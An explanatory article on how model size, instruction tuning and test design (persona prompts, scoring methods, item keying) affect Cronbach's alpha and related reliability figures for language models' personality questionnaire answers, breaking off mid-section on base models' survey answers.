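# How model size and instruction tuning affect the reliability of language models' questionnaire answers

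## What reliability means when a language model fills in a questionnaire

Psychologists measure personality and values mostly with questionnaires. A person rates a series of short statements, called *items*, and the psychologist combines the ratings into a score for a trait such as extraversion. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They can interpret a model's score as they would a person's only if the model's answers to items about the same trait agree with one another. Psychologists call this agreement internal consistency, and it is one form of reliability.

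Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave two personality questionnaires to 18 language models. They concluded that the evidence for reliable and valid scores is stronger for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), makes the claim in nearly the same words.

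More consistent answers from larger and better-trained models can be interpreted in two ways. The models may develop something like a trait, a lasting disposition that shows across situations and helps to explain behaviour. Or they may only become better at imitating the answers that a described or typical person would give, with no matching disposition behind them. Both interpretations predict more consistent answers, so reliability figures cannot show which is correct. The wording of the original work is compatible with both. Serapio-García and colleagues call the personality "synthetic" throughout, but they also write of latent personality levels that show up in a model's behaviour. The published abstract adds that a model's style of response can mimic human traits, and St John's College, Cambridge, also used "mimic" in *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*.

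### Items, keying and recoding

Most of this research uses the Big Five, a model of personality with five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Serapio-García and colleagues mainly used the IPIP-NEO, a free questionnaire with 300 items, 60 for each trait. Respondents rate each item from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). The researchers also used the Big Five Inventory (BFI), which covers the same traits with 44 items.

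For extraversion, "I am an extrovert" is a forward-keyed item because agreeing with it shows more of the trait, while "I am an introvert" is reverse-keyed because agreeing shows less. Before averaging, the researcher subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6, so that 1 becomes 5, 2 becomes 4, and 3 stays the same. Someone who answers 5 to the first item and 2 to the second gets an extraversion score of 4.5, the average of 5 and 4.

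A respondent who gives both items a 4 has values of 4 and 2 after recoding, for a score of 3. A moderately extraverted person would get the same score, so the average hides the contradiction between the two answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, cites evidence that models sometimes agree with both statements. If both items had been forward-keyed, the same habit of agreeing would have looked like consistent extraversion, which is one way response bias distorts reliability figures.

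Recoding mistakes are also common. If a scoring script doesn't recode the reverse-keyed items, sensible answers to them will correlate negatively with answers to the other items, and the scale will look unreliable. Anyone who finds a surprisingly low reliability figure should check the scoring key before drawing conclusions about the model.

### Base models, instruction tuning and size

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The result, called a base model, continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained specifically to answer questions.

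Instruction tuning trains a model further on a smaller set of examples, changing its internal weights so that it follows requests. Flan-PaLM is Google's base model PaLM after training on the FLAN collection of instruction examples. The term also covers models trained on people's preferences between responses, as chat models often are. Two "instruction-tuned" models from different companies may therefore have been tuned in very different ways.

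Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The PaLM models in the study had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Some models run only part of the network for each token, and for these Serapio-García and colleagues count only the active parameters, which number 12.9 billion in Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. OpenAI does not publish exact sizes for its GPT models. The newest of the 18 models is an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, added in a revision of the paper, so the results do not cover models released since then.

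### Three kinds of reliability

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement in psychology, splits an observed score into a true score and an error that does not correlate with it. Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores, and then some more about measurement*, define reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = true-score variance / (true-score variance + error variance)

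Researchers can't observe true scores, so they estimate the ratio indirectly. They can give the same test twice and correlate the results (test-retest reliability, or stability), or correlate two versions of the test (parallel-forms reliability). If they give the test only once, they can treat its items as repeated attempts to measure one thing and calculate how strongly the answers vary together (internal consistency). The claim about larger and instruction-tuned models rests mainly on internal consistency.

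Lin applies all three kinds of reliability to language models. Stability concerns whether a model answers consistently when given the same questionnaire again, and parallel forms are prompts with different wording but the same meaning. The review opens with a parallel-forms failure from Oh and Demberg (2025), who found that relabelling two options in a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences.

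In human research the three estimates are often close, and there is a mathematical reason. Heo, Kim and Faith (2015), in *Statistical power as a function of Cronbach alpha of instrument questionnaire items*, assume that every item equals the respondent's true score plus an independent error, with the same error variance for all items. Under those assumptions Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of internal consistency, equals the test-retest correlation of the total scores.

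Language models easily violate the assumption about errors. Serapio-García and colleagues took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. Under that rule, an identical prompt should return an identical answer, including any error, so the retest correlation would be at or near 1 even for a model whose answers make no sense. A model's answers can also be consistent with one another within each sitting but shift in level when the option labels change. Calling answers "reliable" is therefore not very informative without specifying the kind of reliability.

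### Cronbach's alpha and two companions

The usual index of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

alpha = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Each variance is calculated across respondents. The total score's variance is the sum of the item variances plus twice the sum of the covariances between each pair of items. If the items are uncorrelated, the covariances are zero, the fraction equals 1 and alpha is 0. The more the items vary together, the more the total's variance exceeds the sum of the item variances, and the closer alpha gets to 1. Alpha is negative when the average covariance between items is negative.

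Calculating alpha requires respondents who differ. One model answering one fixed prompt produces a single answer sheet and no variance, so researchers create a sample by varying the prompt, usually with short descriptions of people for the model to answer as. Serapio-García and colleagues made 1,250 such combinations. The alpha in their tables describes those 1,250 answer sheets as a group, not the model's answers without a persona.

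A high alpha also does not show how many things a scale measures. *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness* shows algebraically that alpha depends on the mean covariance between items, not on how the covariances are distributed. If six items all correlate at 0.30 with one another, alpha is 0.72. If they instead form two groups of three, with correlations of 0.60 within each group and 0.10 between the groups, the mean correlation is still 0.30 and alpha is still 0.72, but the scale now measures two loosely related things.

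For this reason, careful studies report other coefficients alongside alpha. Guttman's lambda-6 uses multiple regression to predict each item from all the others and treats only the unexplained variance as error, which makes it less sensitive to differences in variance between items. McDonald's omega uses a factor model, in which the items reflect one or more underlying variables to different degrees, and estimates the share of score variance that the common factor explains. Widaman and Revelle recommend omega over alpha when a single factor fits but some items reflect it more strongly than others. Neither coefficient replaces checking whether a single factor fits.

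Serapio-García and colleagues called a scale acceptable only if alpha, lambda-6 and omega all reached 0.70. They labelled values of 0.80 and above good, and 0.90 and above excellent.

### What questionnaire length does to alpha

Those labels take no account of how many items a scale has, and this matters a great deal for a questionnaire as long as the IPIP-NEO. When the items have equal variances, or after the researcher standardizes them, alpha reduces to

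alpha = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

where r is the mean correlation between items. Take r = 0.10, a weak relation by any standard. Ten standardized items contribute 10 units of variance of their own, and their 90 covariance terms add 9, so the total has a variance of 19 and alpha is about 0.53. Sixty items contribute 60 units of their own, but now there are 3,540 covariance terms, which add 354. Alpha is about 0.87. The items are no more closely related than before. There are more of them, and the number of covariance terms grows roughly with the square of the number of items.

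| Mean correlation between items | Alpha with 10 items | Alpha with 60 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

With 60 items per trait, then, an IPIP-NEO scale reaches "good" on a mean correlation of 0.10, while a ten-item scale needs 0.40 for the same figure. Heo and colleagues draw the practical consequence that one should hold the number of items fixed when comparing alphas. They also give the formula in reverse, which lets a reader recover the mean correlation from a published alpha:

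r = alpha / (k − alpha (k − 1))

For a 60-item questionnaire, the customary minimum reliability of 0.70 corresponds to a mean correlation between items of just under 0.04, so it is very easy to meet.

Scale length does not directly undermine the comparison between models, since every model in the study answered the same 300 items. But it makes the absolute labels generous and compresses differences at the top of the range. On a 60-item scale, alphas of 0.95 and 0.98 look almost the same, but they correspond to mean inter-item correlations of about 0.24 and 0.45. Two large models with nearly equal alphas may thus differ considerably in how consistent their answers are, so converting alphas to mean correlations is useful for judging whether size still matters among large models. The conversion is exact only for standardized items and a good approximation where item variances are similar.

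Lambda-6 also rises with the number of items, and omega can too. Widaman and Revelle show that omega equals alpha when all items reflect a single factor to the same degree and their errors are unrelated, so in that case omega must rise with length just as alpha does. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore overstate when they describe omega as unaffected by the number of items.

A higher alpha is not always better. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, a guide for test developers, reports acceptable ranges that start at 0.70 and run up to 0.95. It also cites a recommended maximum of 0.90, because a very high value may mean that some items repeat the same question in different words. The range that Serapio-García and colleagues call excellent therefore starts at the point where the guide suggests checking for redundant items. With 60 items, a high alpha is weaker evidence of redundancy, since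 length alone can raise alpha above 0.90. *Cronbach’s Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items* proposes a correction for items that overlap in meaning, which is a sensible precaution with language models because they learned entirely from text.

The alpha that people produce on the same questionnaire is a better benchmark than any fixed cut-off. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer three workplace questionnaires on behalf of real Lithuanian employees and compared the results with the employees' own answers. They found that the models tend to produce respondents who are too coherent and vary too little, and they warn that such data make alpha and omega look better than the human data warrant. An alpha above the human figure is also a departure from human answers, but it improves a model's position in a ranking based on alpha alone.

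### Validity, and how a reliable score can measure the wrong thing

Validity concerns what a score means. Psychologists collect several kinds of evidence for validity, and Serapio-García and colleagues set a numerical standard for two of them.

Convergent validity requires that scores agree with those from another test of the same trait. For example, extraversion scores on the IPIP-NEO should correlate with extraversion scores on the BFI, and the threshold was a correlation of at least 0.60. Discriminant validity requires that scores agree less with tests of other traits. The threshold for this was an average gap of at least 0.40 between the correlations of matching scales and those of non-matching scales.

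Criterion validity requires that scores relate to something outside the test in the way theory predicts. In people, for example, agreeableness goes with less aggression, and openness with more creativity. The criteria in this part of the study were 11 other questionnaire scales, which the same model completed under the same prompts. These criteria were only loosely outside the test, because a habit of answering shared across the questionnaires could produce the expected correlations by itself. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge this risk and added a text-writing task to address it.

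A questionnaire must be reliable to measure the trait it is meant to measure, but reliability is far from sufficient. The term "true score" is misleading because it covers whatever the items share across respondents, including influences unrelated to the trait. If some prompts lead a model to describe its character favourably and others unfavourably, its answers to every conscientiousness item will rise and fall with favourability, once reverse-worded items are recoded. Alpha will be high, and a second conscientiousness questionnaire will agree with the first, but the score will measure how flattering the self-description is. A discriminant check ought to expose the problem, since agreeableness and emotional stability scores would rise and fall with the conscientiousness score. Lin calls this pattern factorial collapse and describes it as a likely product of training models to be agreeable.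 The answers cluster at the desirable end of the scale, and the correlations between items increase.

A model that also passes the discriminant check is harder to interpret. Lin relies on a criterion from Borsboom and colleagues (2004), under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the thing tested and changes in it cause changes in the score. A model's answers to "I worry about the future" may correlate with its other answers just as a person's would, but that wouldn't settle whether anything in the model plays the part that anxiety plays in a person. Lin calls statistical regularities that researchers mistake for psychological phenomena "measurement phantoms". A skilled imitator of human answers would also reproduce the correlations between traits, so we would expect good convergent and discriminant figures whether the model has the trait or only imitates people's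 answers.

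## Turning a model into a sample of respondents

Calculating Cronbach's alpha requires a group of respondents whose answers differ. Psychologists recruit people, but a language model is a single system, so the tester has to decide what counts as a respondent.

Researchers can build a sample of respondents from language models in four main ways. One model can answer under many persona prompts, which are short descriptions of the person it should answer as. Many models can each fill in the questionnaire once. One model can answer the same prompt many times, with random sampling producing the differences. Or one model can answer on behalf of real survey participants, using a profile of each. Every design produces a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. Alpha can be computed from any of these tables, but the meaning of a high value depends on why the rows differ.

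| Design | What differs between rows | What a high alpha would mean |
|---|---|---|
| One model, many persona prompts | The description and the wording of the prompt | The prompts shift the answers to a trait's items together |
| Many models, one row each | The models | Models that score high on one item of a scale score high on the others |
| One model, sampled repeatedly | Chance, and any earlier answers in the same conversation | Early answers carry over to later ones |
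| One model, real participants' profiles | The participants' details or past answers | The profiles shift the answers to a trait's items together, as they may or may not do in the participants themselves |

### The 1,250 profiles of Serapio-García and colleagues

The claim that larger and instruction-tuned models give more reliable answers comes from a study by Serapio-García and colleagues, who had models answer questionnaire items as assigned personas. They tested six base models and twelve instruction-tuned ones from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Each prompt contained, in order, a fixed instruction to respond in a way that matched a description, the description itself, a lead-in phrase, a single questionnaire item, and a request for a rating with the response options spelled out.

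The researchers varied three of these parts. They took 50 biographical descriptions from PersonaChat, a dialogue dataset. One describes a person who works in an animal shelter, loves mushroom ravioli and has never met their father. They wrote five lead-ins, such as "Considering the statement" and "Thinking about the statement". For each questionnaire, they also wrote five answer formats, which are slightly different wordings of the same request for a rating. Combining the three parts gives 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 profiles.

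Under every profile, each model answered the IPIP-NEO, the BFI and 75 items from the scales that served as criteria. This came to 419 items per profile and 523,750 answers per model. The profiles stayed the same across questionnaires, so the researchers could pair a profile's extraversion score on the IPIP-NEO with its score on the BFI.

For the five PaLM-family models, they found the most probable response option by reading the probabilities directly. For the other 13, they used constrained decoding, in which software blocks every continuation except the response options and the model outputs the most likely one. Neither method is meant to add randomness, so the differences between rows should come from the prompts alone.

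Most of the 50 descriptions are about food, jobs, pets and family, but some describe personality directly. One person is "usually very shy" and has trouble getting along with family, another has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out, and a third says people notice how organized they are. To produce coherent variation in extraversion, a model only needs to understand the description and apply "shy" to every item about parties and strangers.

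The rows are also much less independent than 1,250 separate people would be. Each description appears in 25 of them, and a few descriptions nearly repeat each other. Two, for example, use almost the same sentences to describe a widow who wants to be a famous photographer. Serapio-García and colleagues also duplicated personas and combined them with changes of wording, and they give this as one reason why ordinary factor analysis was not appropriate for their data. They judged that it did not create enough random variation between individuals, but they ran an exploratory factor analysis anyway, "with great caution".

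They did not extend the warning to alpha, and duplication does less damage there. Copying every row 25 times would leave alpha unchanged. It would, however, make the estimate look far more precise than it is. Survey statisticians correct for clustered samples with the formula

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of rows, m the number of rows in each cluster, and ρ the correlation between rows in the same cluster. If the 25 rows that share a description correlate at 0.5, the 1,250 rows are worth about 96 independent ones. If they correlate perfectly, they are worth 50. The formula applies strictly to averages and is only a rough guide for alpha, but the remedy is simple: anyone who puts a confidence interval on a persona-based alpha should resample whole descriptions, not single rows.

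### Why persona designs favour models that respond to the prompt

A trait score is the average of k items, and averaging divides the variance of independent errors by k. The share of variance that comes from true scores is then:

reliability = V / (V + E/k)

Here V is the variance of true scores between profiles and E is the error variance of a single item.

Two models with the same score without a persona and the same item noise can differ in reliability if one follows persona prompts more closely. For example, two hypothetical models both score 3.6 on extraversion without a persona, and both have an item error variance of 1.0 on a 60-item scale, so E/k is about 0.017. Persona prompts barely change the first model's true scores, which have a variance of 0.02 across profiles, or a standard deviation of 0.14 points. Its reliability is 0.02 / 0.037, or about 0.55, which is below the customary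 minimum of 0.70. The second model follows the prompts more closely, so its true scores have a variance of 0.20, or a standard deviation of 0.45 points. Its reliability is about 0.92, which Serapio-García and colleagues would label excellent.

| True variance between profiles | Error variance per item | Reliability with 60 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

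The last row matters when comparing a small model with a large one, because cutting the error to a tenth has exactly the same effect on reliability as increasing the response to the prompt tenfold. A higher alpha for the larger model could therefore mean either that it answers with less noise or that its answers change more from one persona to the next. Publishing the variance of the trait scores across profiles alongside alpha would separate the two explanations and require no new data.

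There is some evidence that responsiveness differs between models. In a separate experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues told models to show a trait at its lowest or highest level. Between the two extremes, the median scores of Mistral 7B Instruct moved by an average of 0.78 points, while those of Flan-PaLM 540B moved by 3.67 out of a possible 4. Those prompts named the traits and the biographical descriptions mostly don't, so the difference between models may be smaller in the reliability data, though it is unlikely to disappear.

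If a model gave the same sensible answers under all 1,250 profiles, its answers would have no variance and its alpha would be undefined, even though on one view of personality it would have the steadiest one in the study. Something like this happened on a small scale. An instruction-tuned PaLM model with 62 billion parameters gave identical answers to two items under every profile, and the researchers had to drop both items before they could calculate reliability for those scales.

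Alpha also depends on the sample in human psychometrics, where it falls if the people tested resemble one another. But psychologists don't usually invent their respondents, whereas someone testing a model can raise alpha by replacing bland descriptions of respondents with vivid ones, without changing the model.

### Many models, repeated runs and real participants

Counting each model as one respondent avoids the need for personas. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave questionnaires and choice tasks to 56 instruction-tuned models in their default state. With this approach, alpha is calculated across the whole panel, so no single model has its own. Testing whether size affects alpha requires splitting the panel by size, as Meyer and colleagues did at 7.5 billion parameters, with enough models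 in each group. A high alpha would mean that models differ from one another in a consistent direction across a scale's items. This could reflect a trait or a tendency to choose high numbers, and Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the variation between models to tendencies of the second kind.

It is also unclear which models belong in the panel. Meyer and colleagues count the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as two respondents because each is a distinct trained system. However, both come from the same developer, so it is hard to say how independent they are. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, checked for this by removing each developer's models in turn. He also ran every item 30 times per model, but weighted the runs so that each model counted once, for an effective sample of 25. Serapio-García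 and colleagues, by contrast, entered all 1,250 overlapping profiles as separate observations.

Repeated sampling does not suit alpha, even though it is the design closest to giving a test twice. If the prompt never changes and each item goes into a fresh conversation, the random draws on different items are independent. The expected covariances between items are therefore zero, and alpha will be close to 0. This is true both of a model that answers at random and of one that nearly always gives 5 to "I am an extrovert" and 1 to "I am an introvert", because the second model's rare departures from those answers are unrelated. Repeated runs can show how stable each answer is, which is a different kind of reliability.

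A model's answers may have no variance to analyse. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model the BFI-2, a 60-item revision of the Big Five Inventory. Without personas, the two GPT models gave the same answer to most items every time, even with more random sampling, so the researchers could not run a factor analysis. Contreras used newer models and items about chatbot behaviour and found some variation on every item within every model, so the problem is not universal.

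Sühr and colleagues worked around this by fixing the answer to the first question at one of the five options and having the model answer the other 59 in the same conversation. Any differences between answer sheets therefore started with that one fixed answer. They compared this "seeded" design with two persona designs that used 100 PersonaChat descriptions. The alphas are averages over the five traits.

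| Model | Personas, each item in a fresh conversation | Personas, all items in one conversation | No persona, first answer seeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B chat | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

On the same questionnaire, GPT-4 comfortably passes the 0.70 minimum for alpha with personas but fails it without them. Llama 2 does best when the answer sheets differ only in a planted answer, which looks more like carry-over from earlier answers than like personality. Sühr and colleagues would not interpret any of these alphas as reliability, because the factor model behind them fits the data badly. The comparison still shows how much alpha depends on the source of the variance.

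The clear advantage of the design with real participants is that their actual answers are known. Nobody knows how an invented persona, such as the ravioli-lover from the animal shelter, would have rated "I am the life of the party". With real participants, the tester can compare the model's alpha with the human alpha on the same items and also check whether the model's answers match the right person. The study of Lithuanian employees by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, in which the simulated respondents were overly coherent, used this design.

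The content of the profile also matters, because a record of someone's past answers gives the model more information about how that person would respond than a few demographic facts do. Meyer and colleagues included a condition that used such records, taken from 1,507 participants in a study of risk preference. At each item, the prompt contained the participant's real answers to the earlier items, and the researchers recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the next answer. If a model predicts these answers well, alpha will partly measure how consistent the participants were, because the model's answers will reproduce that consistency.

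### How to read the answers

Once the tester has chosen the respondents, there are three more choices to make, and each of them can change alpha.

The first choice is whether to use the probabilities of the response options or the text that the model generates. This matters most for base models, which may follow a questionnaire item with another item or a comment instead of a rating. A tester who relies on generated text will therefore have many missing answers. Sühr and colleagues recorded any GPT reply outside the valid options as a 3, the neutral answer. Applied to a base model, that rule would produce many neutral ratings, and a comparison with an instruction-tuned model would partly measure which of them follows the answer format.

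Reading option probabilities removes the missing answers, but it can hide a model's failure to answer the question. A base model might give the options 1 to 5 a combined probability of 1%, with 0.4% on option 4, and put the other 99% on text that isn't a rating. The scoring rule would return 4, just as it would for a model that put 90% on that option. Constrained decoding can hide the problem in the same way. Testers who compare base and instruction-tuned models should use one method for both and report the total probability on valid answers. A low total would suggest that a base model's poor alpha reflects its failure to treat the prompt as a question much more than its "personality".

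Picking the top option also discards information about near-ties. If one profile gives 51% to option 3 and 49% to option 4, and another gives 49% and 51%, the recorded answers differ by a full point although the probabilities differ by only two percentage points. A shift from 95% to 55% on option 3 does not change the recorded answer. Weighting each option by its probability gives expected scores of 3.49 and 3.51 for the near-tie, and 3.05 and 3.45 for the larger shift if option 4 receives the remaining probability.

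There is a case for scoring instruction-tuned models on the text they generate. Serapio-García and colleagues concede that people mostly use language models to generate text, so generated answers might be a more realistic guide to behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, used generated answers for 17 models, citing earlier findings that these are more reliable than the probabilities of the first token. A chat model may open with "I would say", in which case the first token isn't a rating. The two methods agree more closely when the model has to reply in a strict format. Contreras averaged 30 generated answers per item, and for the seven models whose probabilities were available, these averages correlated at 0.999 with the probability-weighted scores.

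A tester also chooses whether to give each item a fresh context or run the whole questionnaire in one conversation. With fresh contexts, any agreement between answers has to come from the model and the profile. In a single conversation, the prompt also contains the earlier answers, and the model can stay consistent with them or repeat the same number. Human respondents remember their earlier answers too, so the single conversation is arguably closer to how people take the test. Serapio-García and colleagues chose fresh contexts to exclude effects of item order and because models handle long prompts less well. They add that base models give too much weight to the most recent text, so putting 300 items in one prompt would especially disadvantage them. In the persona runs of Sühr and colleagues, moving to one conversation raised Llama 2's alpha by 0.09 and the GPT models' alphas by only 0.02.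 Because the effect differs between models, a tester can't apply a standard correction when comparing studies that used different methods.

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At zero the model always outputs the most probable token, and at higher values it sometimes outputs less probable ones. In a persona design with fresh contexts, sampling adds independent error to every item, which lowers alpha, most of all for weakly responsive models. If sampling added 0.5 to the error variance in the worked example, the reliability of 0.92 would fall to 0.89 and the reliability of 0.55 to 0.44. Serapio-García and colleagues object to sampling because it may add different amounts of variance to different items, which makes reliability figures hard to interpret. Averaging many runs per item avoids most of the problem but requires many more queries.

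### Is a model an individual or a population?

The choice of design depends on a question that researchers have not settled. Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little, or whether its probabilities for a given prompt describe a population, with each answer coming from one member. They note that published work takes both positions, and they test both.

Assigning a model different personas makes sense if the model is viewed as a population of respondents. It can write as a shy editor or a boastful actor, and no single persona is obviously the real respondent. Jung and colleagues object that the results may then depend on which personas the tester chose. Sühr and colleagues make the more basic objection that nobody knows how telling a respondent who to be affects a personality test, even when the respondent is human.

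Meyer and colleagues defend the individual view on the practical grounds that a deployed model's default behaviour is the most relevant to how people use it. But they too call it an open question what a "model individual" is. Jung and colleagues also treat each model as an individual, so they don't report alpha. Alpha needs a sample of individuals who differ in meaningful ways, and they see no agreed account of what such differences between models would be. Instead, they measure how many of a model's answers stay the same when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Most models kept at least three quarters of their answers when a question mark replaced the colon at the end of the prompt. But when the researchers reversed the order of the response options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on a sexism questionnaire.

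A tester doesn't have to settle the question, but the conclusion has to match the design. A reliability figure from human research applies to the next person who takes the test because that person comes from the same population as the sample. By the same reasoning, an alpha from 1,250 profiles applies to another profile of the same kind, but not to the model without a persona. In its abstract, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* claims reliable measurements only for some models "under specific prompting configurations". Accounts of the work that omit this phrase present a finding about personas as a finding about the model's own character.

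## Comparing base and instruction-tuned models of the same size

GPT-4o and the base version of Llama 2 7B differ in size, training data, developer, age and instruction tuning, so any of these could explain it if GPT-4o's answers are more consistent. A fairer test of instruction tuning compares a base model with the model that its developer produced by training it further. Both have the same number of parameters and learned from the same original text. If the tester also gives them the same prompts and reads their answers in the same way, a difference in consistency should come from the further training.

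Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models, including six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models of the same size. Both models in each pair answered under the same 1,250 persona profiles, and the researchers used the same method to read both models' answers.

### The six pairs

The table gives Cronbach's alpha for one trait, neuroticism, and the average convergent correlation between IPIP-NEO and BFI scores. The minimum standards were 0.70 for alpha and 0.60 for the correlation.

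| Pair | Alpha, base | Alpha, tuned | Convergent correlation, base | Convergent correlation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B and Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B and Chat | 0.03 | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 13B and Chat | 0.02 | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 70B and Chat | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B and Instruct | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Mixtral 8x7B and Instruct | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

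Across all five traits, base PaLM 62B had alphas from −0.55 to 0.67, while Flan-PaLM 62B had alphas from 0.84 to 0.96. No base model came near the standard for convergent validity. In all six pairs, the tuned model had the higher convergent correlation on every trait, for a total of 30 comparisons. These are weaker evidence than 30 independent results would be, because the pairs come from only three developers and three of the pairs are Llama 2 models.

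These figures come from the preprint, which is slightly inconsistent. For Llama 2-Chat 70B, it gives an average convergent correlation of 0.80 in the text and 0.82 in a summary table. The discrepancy matters more for discriminant validity, which required an average gap of at least 0.40, because one table gives this model a passing gap of 0.42 and another gives a failing 0.39. The abstract of the published version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, gives no figures, so exact values would need to be checked in the full journal article.

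Mistral 7B's answers remain inconsistent after instruction tuning. Serapio-García and colleagues report that tuning made its reliability figures about 2.7 times higher, but this ratio means little because the base model's figures were so close to zero. The tuned model's alpha of 0.45 on 60 items corresponds to a mean correlation between items of about 0.01, compared with about 0.06 for Llama 2-Chat 7B, a tuned model of the same size, and about 0.29 for Flan-PaLM 62B. Instruction tuning therefore does not guarantee consistent answers, and the improvement seems to depend heavily on how the developer did the tuning.

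### Why PaLM 62B had negative alphas beside an omega of 1.00

The base PaLM model's reliability figures conflict. Its omega was 1.00 on every IPIP-NEO scale and its lambda-6 was between 0.92 and 0.99, which would normally indicate excellent reliability. But its alpha was negative for conscientiousness and openness. Serapio-García and colleagues report the mismatch and call the answers highly inconsistent, but they do not explain why the three figures differ so much.

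A wrong scoring key is an unlikely cause, since Flan-PaLM 62B did very well on the same items. A better explanation is that the base model's ratings moved up and down together regardless of which way an item was worded. This is an inference not found in any source, but we can check whether such answers would produce the reported figures.

Suppose that "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert" both receive a 3 under one profile and a 4 under another. After recoding, the first item rises from 3 to 4 while the second falls from 3 to 2. The items now have a perfect negative correlation, and their total does not change at all. On a full scale, most of the movement in the forward-keyed items cancels the movement in the reverse-keyed ones. Let f be the number of forward-keyed items and q the number of reverse-keyed items, with f + q = 60. If the common movement has variance B and each item has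 an independent error with variance E, then

variance of the total score = (f − q)² B + 60E

sum of the item variances = 60 (B + E)

When f and q are nearly equal, the variance of the total is smaller than the sum of the item variances, which makes alpha negative. Lambda-6 can stay high because a negative correlation is as useful as a positive one for predicting an item from the others. Omega can be higher still, because some programs automatically reverse any item that runs against the common factor. The omega function in psych, the R package that Serapio-García and colleagues used for their exploratory factor analysis, does this by default. If they also used that function to compute omega, it would have undone the recoding.

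The next table sets E to one-twentieth of B and varies only the split between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

| Forward and reverse items | Calculated alpha, lambda-6, omega | Closest PaLM 62B scale | Reported alpha, lambda-6, omega |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 and 24 | 0.58, 0.98, 1.00 | Extraversion | 0.57, 0.98, 1.00 |
| 34 and 26 | 0.06, 0.95, 1.00 | Neuroticism | 0.10, 0.96, 1.00 |
| 33 and 27 | −0.63, 0.92, 1.00 | Conscientiousness | −0.55, 0.93, 1.00 |

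The match is close, but the splits in the table were free to vary, so it shows only that the mechanism can produce such figures. The questionnaire's public scoring key allows a stricter check. About three in five items on the extraversion and agreeableness scales are keyed the same way, and these scales have PaLM's two highest alphas. The conscientiousness scale is almost evenly balanced and has the lowest alpha. This order fits the mechanism, but the simple calculation would give such a balanced scale an alpha far below −0.55, so the items can't all have moved by the same amount.

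Other results from the base model also fit this explanation. Its IPIP-NEO scores correlated at only 0.05 on average with BFI scores for the same trait, but at 0.29 with BFI scores for other traits. Unrelated traits would correlate in this way if the ratings on all items rose and fell together. The model also passed one criterion check, because its agreeableness scores correlated negatively with its aggression scores, much as they do in people. Most agreeableness items are reverse-keyed, whereas nearly all the items on the aggression questionnaire are forward-keyed. Higher ratings on every item would therefore lower the agreeableness score and raise the aggression score, producing a negative correlation even if the model ignored the items' content.

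The base Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters failed differently from PaLM, in that their lambda-6 was also close to zero (0.11 or less), so their answers to different items were almost unrelated. It isn't clear whether this is a real difference between PaLM and Llama 2, because the researchers read PaLM's option probabilities directly but used constrained decoding for Llama 2.

Testers can distinguish these failures by correlating forward-keyed with reverse-keyed items *before* recoding. Sensible answers should produce a clearly negative correlation. A positive correlation suggests that the ratings moved together regardless of wording, and one near zero suggests that the answers are mostly unrelated.

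### Base models' survey answers before and after randomizing the options

Earlier work had given reasons to distrust base models' questionnaire answers. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 base and tuned models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large demographic survey by the US Census Bureau. The questions covered topics such as sex, health insurance and income. The researchers gave the models no persona, labelled the options A, B and so on, and recorded the probability of each letter as the next token. A later revision of the paper includes Llama 3.

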